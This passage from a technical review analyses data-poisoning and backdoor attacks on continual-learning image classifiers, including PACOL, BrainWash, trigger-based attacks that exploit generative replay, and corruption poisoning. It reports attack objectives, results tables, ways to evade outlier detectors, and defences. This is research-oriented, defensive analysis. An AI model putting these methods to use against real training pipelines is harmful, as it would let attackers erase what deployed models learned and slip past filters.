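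On rotated MNIST, the attack harmed online EWC and SI more than EWC. At a poisoning rate of 10%, accuracy on task 1 fell by about 5 points under EWC, 8 under online EWC and 10 under SI. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC is more robust because it stores separate importance values for each old task, which keeps the weights closer to the best values for the target task. They did not test this explanation.

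### How much the weights add

The 2023 paper compares PACOL's white-box version with its gray-box and black-box versions, which rely on a surrogate model. The gray-box surrogate differs from the victim only in its starting weights. On rotated MNIST with the regularization-based methods, the black-box surrogate's architecture differs only modestly from the victim's, with 100 units in each hidden layer instead of 400. The difference is larger on the colour images, where the victim is a ResNet and the surrogate is a VGG, which are two standard families of image classifier.

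The next table gives accuracy (%) on task 1 at the end of training. The poison rate is 5% in tasks 4 and 5, except for split CIFAR-10, where it is 3%. Split SVHN uses photographs of house numbers, with two digits per task.

| Victim and benchmark | Clean | White-box PACOL | Gray-box PACOL | Black-box PACOL | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
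| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |
| Generative replay, split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

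On rotated MNIST, an attacker who knows more about the model does only slightly more damage. Under generative replay, the white-box attacker removes 9.9 points and the black-box attacker 6.3. On split MNIST, the black-box figure is slightly lower than the white-box one, but the margins of error are about four points either way, so the three versions of the attack are indistinguishable. The same is true on split SVHN. Liu and Ditzler conclude that white-box attacks cause the largest drops. Their figures support this at the 5% rate on rotated MNIST, but not on the split benchmarks, and not for SI at the 3% rate, where the black-box attack did the most damage.

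Even the rotated MNIST gap may overstate the value of the weights, because the white-box attacker also has the target task's actual training images. The gray-box and black-box attackers have only separate images of the same kind, so the comparison varies both data access and model access. All three attackers need images from the old task, which BrainWash's attacker has to reconstruct from the weights.

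The gap between PACOL and label flipping is far larger. On rotated MNIST with generative replay, label flipping leaves task 1 accuracy at 16.5%, 67 points lower than under PACOL, the white-box attack. The label-flipping attacker knows nothing about the model, but it can insert old images with wrong labels, while the PACOL attacker can only make small changes to current images. In these experiments, what the attacker can write into the data stream matters much more than whether it can see the weights. Pawlak and colleagues call access to several tasks' data or to the trained model unrealistic, but label flipping needs only the data.

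On split CIFAR-10, the only benchmark in the table without digits, PACOL lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points at the 3% rate. Raising the rate to 5% lowers accuracy under the white-box attack only to 75.6%. Label flipping removes 6 points, compared with 78 at the same rate on split MNIST. The results on digits are therefore a poor guide to how well either attack would work on more varied images.

Side effects on the other tasks are harder to interpret. With generative replay on rotated MNIST, accuracy on task 5 was 94.5% in the clean run and about 97% in all nine PACOL runs (three levels of access at three poison rates). If the altered images somehow made the model learn task 5 more thoroughly, some of the lost accuracy on task 1 may be due to ordinary forgetting rather than a well-matched gradient. A comparison with random noise, like Han and colleagues', would help separate the two, but neither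 the 2022 nor the 2023 accuracy tables include one. Without this control, it is also hard to say why the black-box attack does so well on split MNIST. The poison may transfer well between networks, or much of the damage may not depend on the model at all.

Label flipping had less consistent side effects. At the 5% rate under generative replay, it lowered task 2 accuracy on rotated MNIST by about 8 points. In the 2022 experiments, it raised task 2 accuracy on the same benchmark, by 6 points with EWC. PACOL has no equivalent of Han and colleagues' distillation term, so nothing in its objective protects the tasks the attacker wants to leave alone.

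### Why an attacker might choose the weaker attack

The argument for PACOL is that filters detect it less easily. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of one task and used four standard outlier detectors to remove 1% to 5% of that task's data. One detector measures how far each image lies from the average of its labelled class. The others are a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor, which flags points in sparse regions. Each detector worked on either raw pixels, features from the network trained on task 1, or a two-dimensional map of the data.

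The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each detector caught when it could remove 5% of the data. Removing images at random would catch about 5%. The MNIST test used only rotated zeros and ones.

| Detector | MNIST, raw pixels: flipped | MNIST, raw pixels: PACOL | CIFAR-10, network features: flipped | CIFAR-10, network features: PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average | 98.5 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
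| One-class support vector machine | 67.1 | 17.9 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | 76.7 | 6.6 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 19.2 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

On MNIST, the distance test finds nearly every flipped label, because a 0 labelled as a 1 looks nothing like the average 1. It catches PACOL images barely more often than chance. This difference in detection could easily outweigh the difference in the attacks' strength. If an attacker poisons 1% of a task, the flipped examples left after filtering make up about 0.015% of the task, while the PACOL examples left make up more than 0.9%. However, Liu and Ditzler report only how much poison each filter removed, not how a model trained on the remaining data performed.

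Flipped labels may be even easier to catch on a split benchmark. In a task that contains only sixes and sevens, a developer can reject a zero labelled as a one just by checking its label. An attacker could avoid this by labelling the zero as a six or a seven.

PACOL's advantage in avoiding detection is less certain on CIFAR-10. The support vector machine caught 57.7% of the PACOL images when it used network features, slightly more than it caught of the images with flipped labels. If 100 of 10,000 images were poisoned, using it to remove 500 would catch about 58 poisoned images and discard about 442 clean ones. The developer would also have to know to use this detector, since the other three missed almost all of the PACOL images. But PACOL did little damage on CIFAR-10, so avoiding detection there would gain an attacker little.

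No independent replication of PACOL or of Han and colleagues' attack appears to have been published by the end of 2026. Two papers from August 2026 test other forms of label flipping. Kluss and Bunzel gave all the images of one class the label of a class the model had yet to learn, which reduced accuracy on the later class by up to 62% on MNIST with iCaRL. Their attack mainly blocks new learning, so it doesn't show whether flipping the labels of old examples would erase old learning in the same system.

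In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) applied label flipping to network traffic records instead of images. Their model learns to recognize new kinds of cyberattack over four tasks and replays stored examples of the old ones. When the attacker flipped the label of every stored example, final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Sequential training without replay scored 0.52%, so the attack removed the benefit of replay. This attacker needs write access to the developer's store of examples, which neither PACOL nor the earlier flipping attack requires. Ariffin and colleagues point out that anyone monitoring overall accuracy would notice such a collapse at once.

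## What can an attacker do with the model but no data from earlier tasks?

PACOL and the attack by Han and colleagues both need images from the old task they target. If the developer has deleted those images, an attacker has only the trained model and the data for the next task. Abbasi and colleagues designed BrainWash for this situation. They give the example of a home robot that learns one room at a time. The attacker copies the robot's model and alters the training data for the next room, so that the robot forgets the earlier rooms when it learns the new one.

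The attacker has the model's weights from after task T − 1 and all the data for task T, but does not know the victim's learning method or penalty strength. The attacker first uses the weights to generate substitutes for the old data, then searches for noise that, when added to the task T data, makes the model fail on those substitutes.

### Reconstructing the old data

The first step is a model inversion attack, in which the attacker adjusts the pixels of an image until the model gives it a chosen label. For each old task t, the attacker picks labels ŷ at random from that task's classes and looks for a set of images x̂ that solves

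minimize Σ L(x̂, ŷ; θ*, ψ*_t) + Σ [α₁ TV(x̂) + α₂ ‖x̂‖] + α₃ R

Here θ* is the weights that all tasks share, ψ*_t is the weights of task t's own output layer, and L is the classification loss. Minimizing L alone can produce an image that looks like static, because very different inputs can give the same output. The other terms favour plausible images. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes speckle, and the norm ‖x̂‖ penalizes extreme pixel values.

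R exploits batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers that rescales the signals passing through the network. Each batch-normalization layer l stores a running mean m_l and variance v_l of the signals from training. The attacker compares these with the mean μ_l and variance σ²_l that the reconstructed images produce:

R = Σ_l (‖μ_l − m_l‖² + ‖σ²_l − v_l‖²)

Running averages usually give recent data more weight, so the stored values probably describe task T − 1 better than task 1.

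The two-weight model used earlier to illustrate PACOL also shows why the extra terms help. Its weights are (1, 0), and its old example is (1, 0) with label 1. An attacker who sees only the weights can work out that every input of the form (1, x₂) gives the output 1. Adding a small penalty on the norm picks out an input very close to (1, 0), the real example. Without the penalty, the attacker might choose (1, 5). One clean training step on the new task moves the weights to (1, 0.1), which raises the output for (1, 5) to 1.5. The attacker would conclude that the model was forgetting, although its output for the real example is still 1.

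### Finding the noise

The attacker then chooses noise δ for the images of task T by solving a two-level problem:

maximize over δ: Σ_{t<T} Σ L(x̂_t, ŷ_t; θ̃(δ), ψ*_t)

where θ̃(δ) and ψ̃_T(δ) minimize Σ L(x_T + δ, y_T; θ, ψ_T), and no pixel changes by more than ε

The lower line is the victim's training on the poisoned task, which produces new shared weights θ̃ and a new output layer ψ̃_T. The upper line is the resulting error on the stand-ins. The old output layers ψ*_t do not change, so the noise can harm old tasks only by changing the shared weights. Freezing the shared weights and training only a new output layer for each task would prevent this harm, but the model could then learn only what its existing features allowed.

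An exact solution would require tracing the effect of each pixel through the victim's whole training run. Abbasi and colleagues approximate the run with one step of plain fine-tuning:

θ̃(δ) ≈ θ* − η ∇L(x_T + δ, y_T; θ*, ψ_T)

where η is the step size. Each round of the search starts again from θ*, with a new random output layer for task T. In the two-weight model with ε = 0.3, this search changes the new example's first coordinate from 0 to −0.3, the same change as in the PACOL illustration.

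The simulated step leaves out the victim's penalty. Against EWC, as with PACOL, this makes no difference to the first step. But unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, this attacker cannot anticipate how the penalty will affect later steps.

Preparing the attack takes much longer than the training it disrupts. The example commands in Abbasi and colleagues' published code reconstruct the old images over 10,000 steps and optimize the noise for 5,000 epochs, while the victim trains on each task for 20 epochs.

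The problem as stated describes a "reckless" attacker, who does not care whether the model learns task T. A "cautious" attacker expects the developer to check accuracy on the new task, and subtracts a term from the quantity to be maximized:

β Σ L(x_T, y_T; θ̃(δ), ψ̃_T(δ))

This is the trained model's error on the clean images of task T, and β sets how much the attacker cares about it.

### How much of the damage comes from aiming the noise

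Abbasi and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, each split into ten tasks, and tiny ImageNet, split into twenty. Each victim used one of five regularization-based methods (EWC, AFEC, ANCL, MAS or RWALK), with its penalty set to the best strength, and learned all but the last task from clean data. The attacker then altered every image in the last task.

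As a control, the BrainWash paper trained each victim on a last task whose data had random noise added, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. An attacker can add this noise without seeing the model or reading the data. The difference in results between the control and the BrainWash attack therefore measures what the attacker gains from the weights and the current task's data together.

The table gives backward transfer on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, with accuracy (%) on clean images from the last task in brackets.

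| Last task | EWC | AFEC | ANCL | MAS | RWALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 (68.3) | −2.9 (65.6) | −0.1 (81.5) | −1.8 (62.6) | −6.0 (70.1) |
| Random noise | −12.2 (57.5) | −14.4 (52.4) | −3.6 (68.5) | −9.6 (67.5) | −25.5 (48.8) |
| Cautious | −24.7 (42.2) | −24.2 (49.0) | −6.2 (53.8) | −22.8 (50.7) | −32.5 (47.0) |
| Reckless | −29.1 (25.5) | −24.6 (36.9) | −30.4 (44.3) | −17.9 (45.0) | −21.6 (53.5) |

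With EWC, the reckless attack raises forgetting by 23.9 points over the clean run. Random noise alone adds 7.0 of those points, and the other 16.9 depend on aiming the noise. The next table shows averages over all fifteen combinations of method and dataset.

| Last task | Forgetting, ε = 0.1 | Last-task accuracy (%), ε = 0.1 | Forgetting, ε = 0.3 | Last-task accuracy (%), ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
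| Clean | 3.6 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| Random noise | 3.7 | 61.3 | 13.7 | 49.0 |
| Cautious | 11.2 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless | 14.2 | 40.8 | 27.1 | 26.9 |

The effect of model access is easier to isolate at the smaller perturbation bound. At ε = 0.1, random noise has almost no effect on forgetting, and the reckless attack adds 10.5 points beyond it. At ε = 0.3, random noise adds about 10 points, and the reckless attack adds another 13.4. Most of the increase in damage from the smaller bound to the larger therefore comes from noise, which requires no access to the model.

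The control may also be too weak. Optimized noise tends to change many pixels by the maximum allowed amount, ε, whereas uniform noise spreads the changes across the allowed range. If BrainWash changed every pixel by ε, the root-mean-square size of its changes would be about 1.7 times the control's. Random noise that changed every pixel by plus or minus ε would have been a fairer comparison.

On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, random noise caused more forgetting in RWALK than the reckless attack did (25.5 points against 21.6). On the other two datasets, the reckless attack beat random noise against RWALK by less than 5 points. Abbasi and colleagues describe RWALK as notably resistant to BrainWash, but random noise at this bound increased RWALK's forgetting more than any other method's on all three datasets. At ε = 0.1, the reckless attack caused 9 to 11 points more forgetting in RWALK than random noise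 did.

The cautious attacker caused more forgetting than the reckless one in 9 of the 30 comparisons, even though its second goal should make it cause less. The search evidently does not always find the most harmful noise. The results also come without margins of error, so small differences between the two attackers mean little.

The cautious attack also preserves less accuracy on the last task than its name suggests. At ε = 0.3, average accuracy on that task falls from 62.1% to 34.9%, only 8 points above the reckless attack. These figures come from clean test images, but the developer's validation images would be poisoned too. Abbasi and colleagues do not report accuracy on poisoned images, so it is unclear whether even the reckless attack would look suspicious.

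BrainWash also tests three poisoning attacks designed for ordinary training against EWC on CIFAR-100. These caused 19.4 to 22.9 points of forgetting, compared with 29.1 for BrainWash's own attack. MetaPoison caused the most forgetting of the three, and BrainWash takes from it the idea of simulating only a few training steps. If all four attacks had the same perturbation bound, noise that disrupts training in general causes most of the forgetting, and targeting the old tasks adds 6 to 10 points.

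### Reconstructed images against real ones

To test how much the missing data weakens the attack, Abbasi and colleagues ran BrainWash against EWC on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of images for the earlier tasks. Forgetting was 5.2 points without an attack. It rose to 23.6 with images reconstructed from the classification loss alone, 28.8 with the full reconstruction method and 28.2 with the real images. The main experiment reports 29.1 for what appears to be the same attack with full reconstruction, so the small advantage of reconstructed images over real ones is probably due to chance.

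In this test, access to the model fully replaced access to past data. The attacker needs only inputs whose classification depends on the same weights as the old images, not faithful copies of those images. Even the crude reconstructions caused almost twice as much forgetting as random noise. Deleting old data therefore does not protect a developer whose model leaks, at least when the model is a small classifier trained with EWC, the only method tested.

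### Poison rate, penalty strength and number of tasks

Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of images poisoned on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. Forgetting rose with both this share and the size of the noise, and they report that even a small share had a clear effect. The lowest rate they describe is 10% of the last task, or 2% of the images across all five tasks.

Strengthening the penalty, which keeps the weights closer to their old values, was not an effective defence against BrainWash in a test with EWC on ten tasks. The attack increased forgetting at every penalty strength. The strongest penalties weakened it slightly but also greatly reduced the victim's overall performance.

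The attack does less damage when the poisoned task comes later in the stream. With CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, the attack added 16.1 points of forgetting at task 10, 12.4 at task 15 and 11.9 at task 20. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the decline to the poison's falling share of all the data so far, from 10% to 5%. But the victim trains only on the current task, which is fully poisoned in each case, so that share should not matter in itself. The decline seems more likely to come from EWC's accumulated penalties or from the difficulty of damaging nineteen earlier tasks at once instead of nine.

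The attack on ANCL was also repeated with a different architecture, RegNetX, to show that it does not depend on ResNet-18. With RegNetX, the attack added 10.6 points of forgetting, about a third of the 30.3 points it added with ResNet-18. The attack works on both networks, but the strongest CIFAR-100 result in the main table depends heavily on which one is used.

### Methods that store old examples

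The preprint covers only regularization-based methods. The published version adds two exemplar replay methods, basic experience replay (ER) and ER-ACE, which changes the loss so that new classes disturb old ones less. These victim models have a single output layer for all classes and store 1,000 images. They train on class-incremental CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, and the attacker is reckless with ε = 0.3. One version of the attacker reconstructs old images as before, and the other can read the stored ones. The table gives backward transfer, with last-task accuracy (%) in brackets.

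| Last task | ER | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −18.9 (71.2) | −9.8 (80.1) |
| Poisoned, using reconstructed images | −23.1 (53.8) | −16.6 (55.1) |
| Poisoned, using stored images | −27.7 (49.5) | −17.0 (55.9) |

Against replay methods, BrainWash adds 4 to 9 points of forgetting, far less than against EWC. Images reconstructed from the model are also a less reliable substitute for the real data. Access to the stored images raises the added forgetting from 4.2 points to 8.8 against ER, perhaps partly because it shows the attacker exactly which images the victim will replay, but it makes almost no difference against ER-ACE. Abbasi and colleagues report no random-noise control for replay. Random noise at the same bound added 7 points against EWC, so the 4.2 points against ER may not depend on access to the weights.

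Sharshar and colleagues later found a larger effect than the original paper when they compared BrainWash with their own attack on split CIFAR-10, using ER with 500 stored images. BrainWash lowered average final accuracy from 50.4% to 25.5% and raised forgetting from 55.1 points to 75.4. They describe the test as task-incremental, but it was probably class-incremental, because guessing between the two classes in a task would otherwise score 50%. They do not give the perturbation bound or poison rate they used for BrainWash, so it is hard to say why the effect was so much larger.

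### Attacking the new task with the same access

An attacker with the model and the current data can also target the current task. In two of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks, the only thing the attacker needs from an earlier task is one of its labels. The attacker trains a copy of the model on the current task, then repeatedly adjusts the current images using the copy's error with respect to the old label. One attack keeps the version of each image that the copy is most likely to give the old label, and the other keeps the least likely version. The second is meant to require such a large change in the weights that the victim's protection against forgetting blocks the new learning.

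Both attacks work from the old label without reconstructing any images, because the weights already contain what the model associates with that label. Unlike BrainWash, both require the attacker to know the victim's continual learning method.

### Defences

Hu and Duan propose a defence against attackers with this kind of access. After each task, the developer uses the last two weight updates to compute a score designed to cancel out the influence of everything earlier. If the score is far above its recent average, the developer discards both updates, since either task could be the poisoned one. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method flagged every attack. Hu and Duan designed it for attacks of unlimited size and did not test it on BrainWash, whose bounded noise may produce a less noticeable update.

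Pawlak and colleagues also suggest checking each update and restoring the earlier weights if it looks abnormal, but they tested their detector only on image corruptions. *PROACT*, a GitHub repository by the user iretes, targets BrainWash directly. It extends the BrainWash code with a defence called projection and activation constrained training, but the repository's description includes no results.

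## What if the attacker cannot see the model but can train a substitute?

An attacker who cannot copy the victim's model can still exploit the way it learns. Kang and colleagues attack a victim that uses generative replay. Their attacker can read and alter each task's training data as it arrives, but cannot see the classifier, the replay generator or the images it produces. The attacker must also finalize the poison for each task before the next task exists, so it uses poison that does little harm at first and becomes harmful when the victim replays it.

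### How replay makes the poison harmful

Plain label flipping does not allow this delay. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards, which a developer would notice at once. Their attack instead attaches a trigger to each mislabelled image, so the classifier stays accurate on clean test images.

The victim also trains its replay generator on the poisoned data. Suppose an image of a zero has a trigger and the label 1. If the generator learns to produce zeros labelled 1 but fails to reproduce the trigger, the next classifier cannot distinguish these zeros from ordinary ones. It learns to label some ordinary zeros as 1, so accuracy on the old task falls even if the attacker never alters a test image. By contrast, the backdoor attack on generative replay in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners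 Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) uses the trigger at test time.

The trigger must be easy for a classifier to learn but hard for a generator to copy. A small white square fails because generators reproduce it. Random variation is not enough either, since in one trial a Wasserstein GAN, a common type of image generator, easily reproduced squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions. Kang and colleagues settled on the method from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), in which a network computes a different trigger for each image. The table shows what happens to every 1,000 images of a task at the default rates.

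| Images | Trigger | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (backdoored) | Computed from the image itself | Wrong | Teaches the classifier to err when the trigger is present |
| 150 (cross-trigger) | Computed from a different image | Correct | Stops one image's trigger from working on another |
| 600 (clean) | None | Correct | Keeps accuracy on clean images high |

The attacker therefore alters 40% of each task, although the paper gives the poison rate as 25%. For an image x and wrong label y′, a trigger network B computes a pattern, and the attacker multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. A diversity term keeps the patterns different:

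L_div = Σ ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖B(x) − B(x̂)‖

Here x̂ is a second image from the same task. The term is large when two very different images get similar triggers, so reducing it makes their triggers differ more.

### The attacker's own classifier and generators

The trigger networks need a classifier to train against, and the attacker supplies a surrogate. At the start of task t, it copies its surrogate classifier from the previous task and draws labelled images from its surrogate generators, one for each earlier task. It then trains the surrogate classifier Ĉ and the trigger networks together:

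minimize over Ĉ and B: L(Ĉ; D̃_t ∪ Ŝ) + λ L_div

D̃_t is the poisoned data for the new task, Ŝ is the set of images from the surrogate generators, and λ weights the diversity term. When training ends, the attacker fixes the triggers, puts D̃_t into the victim's stream, and trains a new surrogate generator on it for later tasks.

The surrogate generators keep the surrogate classifier close to the victim's. By task 4, the victim uses corrupted replays to help it retain tasks 1 to 3, so the surrogate has to learn under the same conditions. By contrast, in the gray-box and black-box versions of PACOL, the attacker trains only a surrogate classifier.

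This attacker lowers the surrogate's error on the poisoned labels, whereas Han and colleagues' attacker searches for poison that raises error on an old task. The objective here includes no measure of forgetting, or of whether a generator will lose the trigger. Ideally, the attacker would tune the triggers until a generator trained on them produced images that looked clean, but that would mean tracing each trigger's effect through the generator's training. Kang and colleagues rely instead on experiments showing that common generators lose most of these triggers.

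### How far accuracy falls

The victims in these experiments are image classifiers that use a conditional Wasserstein GAN for replay, with a separate generator for each task. A conditional generator produces an image to match a given label.

| Benchmark | Backdoored / cross-trigger images (% of each task) | Accuracy on past tasks under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 25 / 15 | About 25 |
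| Split MNIST | 15 / 10 | 30 |
| Split MNIST | 5 / 5 | Above 70 |
| Split MNIST, surrogate classifier of a different architecture | 5 / 5 | 35 |
| Clothing images, then MNIST | 25 / 15 | 17 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 25 / 15 | 0 |

On split MNIST at the highest rate, accuracy on each current task still reached nearly 100%. On split CIFAR-10, past accuracy was 0% both under attack and without any replay, so the attack cancelled the whole benefit of replay. The result was similar on the two-task sequence of clothing and digits, where accuracy on the clothing was 66% with clean replay, 14% without replay and 17% under attack. When the victim used a conditional variational autoencoder, another type of generator, accuracy on the clothing fell to 27%.

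The attack does much less damage with less poison. On split MNIST, reducing the backdoored share from 15% to 5% more than doubled accuracy on past tasks under attack. Even the lowest setting alters 10% of every task's data, far more than PACOL does, so comparing the two attacks does not show how much model access helps an attacker.

### The mismatched surrogate

At the 5% setting, past accuracy stayed above 70% when the attacker's surrogate resembled the victim, but fell from 90% to 35% when the surrogate had a different architecture. Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but they do not explain why it did more harm when the attacker knew less.

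The paper reports new clean runs for this experiment, but changing the attacker's surrogate cannot affect a run without an attack. The experimenters may therefore have changed the victim's network and kept the surrogate, which could explain the result if the new victim was more fragile. This is a guess, because the paper names neither network. Chance may also have contributed, since past accuracy fluctuates during training and the paper does not mention repeat runs. The paper describes only the classifier as different, so it is unclear whether the attack would work as well with a mismatched surrogate generator.

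A later study gives no reason to expect mismatched surrogates to work better generally. In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-box Poison Attacks?*, Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used surrogates to attack six methods that store examples. They tried four surrogate architectures and five ways of calculating the poison on CIFAR-100. When the surrogates were trained on separate data, average forgetting ranged only from 3.8 to 4.3 points across the four architectures. Against basic replay, the most damaging architecture varied with the calculation, and three of the four ranked first at least once.

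Perla and colleagues also report that surrogates trained on separate images did more harm than those trained on the victim's own dataset. The difference was small, however. Averaged over all combinations, forgetting was 4.0 points with separate images and 3.5 with the victim's dataset. Still, the result suggests that a surrogate can be useful without the victim's training data.

### What the generator loses and what it keeps

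Kang and colleagues used split MNIST to test whether a generator loses the triggers in its training images. They first built detectors, about 97% accurate, for input-aware triggers and for a fixed white square. When they trained a generator on data that included images with the fixed square, the square appeared in almost the same share of its output as of the training data. With input-aware triggers, only 40% of the output had a recognizable trigger, even when 90% of the training images did.

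A detector might miss a trigger that the generator had distorted but that still worked, so the other test used a new classifier. The experimenters trained it on images from a generator whose own training data was 25% backdoored, then showed it real images with triggers. The fixed square still caused an error every time, but the input-aware triggers no longer had any effect.

The evidence that the generator keeps the wrong labels is less clear. After task 5 of split MNIST, a classifier trained on clean digits disagreed with the labels of 24% of the replayed images, close to the 25% that the attacker had mislabelled. But the algorithm appears to choose each wrong label from the other classes in the same task, so the errors should be swaps within a pair, such as a 2 labelled 3. These swaps make up only about 5 of the 24 percentage points. In most of the other errors, the image looks like a digit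 from a different task than its label, which a generator trained on one pair of digits should not be able to draw. Either the classifier misread distorted images, or the experiment drew wrong labels from a wider set than the algorithm's description implies.

Distortion may therefore cause much of the accuracy loss. If three-quarters of the replayed images are labelled correctly, a classifier that follows the majority should still get most clean images right, yet accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25%. On split CIFAR-10 it fell to the same level as without replay, as if the replayed images preserved nothing useful. Kang and colleagues observe that the generator tends to turn triggers into noise. The paper doesn't test a generator trained on images with triggers but correct labels, which would show how much harm the noise does alone.

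Noise would also explain why filtering recovers so little accuracy. The experimenters used a support vector machine on the classifier's internal features to discard 15%, 25% or 35% of the replayed images as outliers. This easily removed clean images with flipped labels, but under the attack, accuracy on past tasks stayed below 50% on split MNIST at every setting and near zero on split CIFAR-10.

The paper does not test neural cleansing, a defence that searches for one pattern that pushes every image into the same class, and relies instead on Nguyen and Tran's finding that triggers specific to each image defeat this search. A simpler check might work better. At the end of each task, the current classifier is still accurate on clean images, so the developer could run it on the new generator's output and count how often its predictions differ from the labels. A mismatch on a quarter of the images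 would be a clear warning.

### Why the type of replay matters

The attacker does not need access to the victim's weights if it knows that the victim replays images from a generator that loses fine detail. The source of the replayed labels also matters. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes conditional replay, which generates images and labels together, from marginal replay, which assigns the labels in a separate step. Kang and colleagues attack conditional replay. The original generative replay method, from *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), is marginal because the old classifier labels the replayed images.

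This difference could decide whether the attack works. The table follows a poisoned zero, originally labelled 1, through each kind of replay.

| Source of the label | Generator reproduces the trigger | Generator loses the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Labelled 1, with trigger: accuracy on clean zeros survives | Labelled 1, without trigger: accuracy on clean zeros falls |
| Old classifier | Labelled 1, with trigger: accuracy on clean zeros survives | Labelled 0, without trigger: accuracy on clean zeros survives |

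Only one of the four cases produces the intended forgetting. In the marginal version, the old classifier corrects the label as soon as the trigger disappears, although noisy images could still do some harm. Kang and colleagues argue that a victim with a single generator, updated after every task, would be easier to attack than one with separate generators, because the attacker could poison the same generator repeatedly. That argument may not apply to Shin and colleagues' version, which has a single generator but takes its labels from the classifier.

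The attack should also do little to a victim that uses EWC without replay, since nothing would break the model's association between the trigger and the wrong label. The model would keep the backdoor and still classify clean images correctly.

### Better generators and stored examples

Developers have reason to move away from the generators in these experiments. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) found that in face-forgery detection, replay from a GAN performed poorly, while replay from diffusion models, which build images by removing noise in steps, worked much better. No one appears to have tested input-aware triggers against diffusion-based replay.

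The closest evidence comes from outside continual learning. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on data in which 10% of the images had a fixed trigger and a wrong label. In one test with the target label, 54% of the generated images showed the wrong object with the trigger, and only 0.5% showed it without the trigger. The attack on replay depends on images that show the wrong object without the trigger. But fixed triggers also survived in the GAN experiments, so this result does not show that diffusion models would preserve input-aware triggers.

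Pan and colleagues also tested WaNet, a subtler attack that slightly warps each image. They trained one classifier on the poisoned images and another on images generated by a diffusion model trained on them. On a ten-class set of photographs with 5% poison, the trigger worked on 99.8% of test images with the first classifier and 3.4% with the second. The second classifier was still 91.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 98.8% for the first. The diffusion model had largely broken the link between the trigger and the wrong label, without the collapse that the attack on replay is meant to cause. A higher poison rate or a long sequence of tasks might change that.

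Diffusion models can still lose a lot of detail in continual learning. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) compares methods using FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). On one benchmark, a diffusion model updated by plain generative replay scored 184.9, while a version that also learned to match the old model's noise predictions scored 25.5. A modern generator may therefore still lose enough detail for the attack to work if the developer keeps retraining it on its own output.

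Some methods avoid most of this loss. *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) compresses old images to about a tenth of their size and reconstructs them with negligible loss of fidelity, using a decoder designed to memorize them. Kang and colleagues reason that a replay system that exactly copies its training data would defeat their attack, because the trigger would return along with the wrong label. The same should hold for methods that store the original images.

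An attacker who can write to a store of examples can cause delayed forgetting more directly. In Ariffin and colleagues' attack, the attacker flips the stored labels after the developer has finished training on a task, so the flipped labels affect only later training. The attack needs no trigger or surrogate model.

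## How much harm can one poisoned task do when the attacker knows nothing else?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker uses the victim's weights, a surrogate or old images to calculate which changes will do the most damage. Single-task poisoning (STP) requires no such calculation. In the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker applies an ordinary corruption, such as blur, to the images of one task and leaves the labels correct. The corruptions come from CIFAR-C, a standard set of distortions that also includes noise, altered contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Researchers normally apply these distortions to test images to measure how well a trained classifier performs on them.

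The simplest version, BASE, applies one corruption to every class in the task. BAIT applies it to only half the classes, so the corruption helps predict the label. Suppose a task contains cats and trucks, and the attacker blurs every cat. The model can then classify every training image correctly by learning that blurred means cat and sharp means truck. Clean test images are all sharp, so it would label every one a truck and score 50%.

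*Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) calls such clues local spurious features because they match the labels well within one task. Networks learn them easily. In experiments from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), deep models learned only the planted shortcut, even when it was too faint to see and mixed with normal features.

BASE blurs the cats and the trucks equally, so the model can't use the blur as a shortcut to tell them apart within the task. It still has to learn how they differ, but from images unlike those in any other task.

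### Damage to the other tasks

The main experiments use CIFAR-100 in six tasks, with 50 classes in the first task and ten in each of the others. The attacker blurs task 4. The victim is a ResNet-32 that stores no examples from earlier tasks, and the scenario is class-incremental. The table gives accuracy (%) at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The last column is the unweighted average of the six tasks, and some of the figures for tasks 1–3 are calculated from it.

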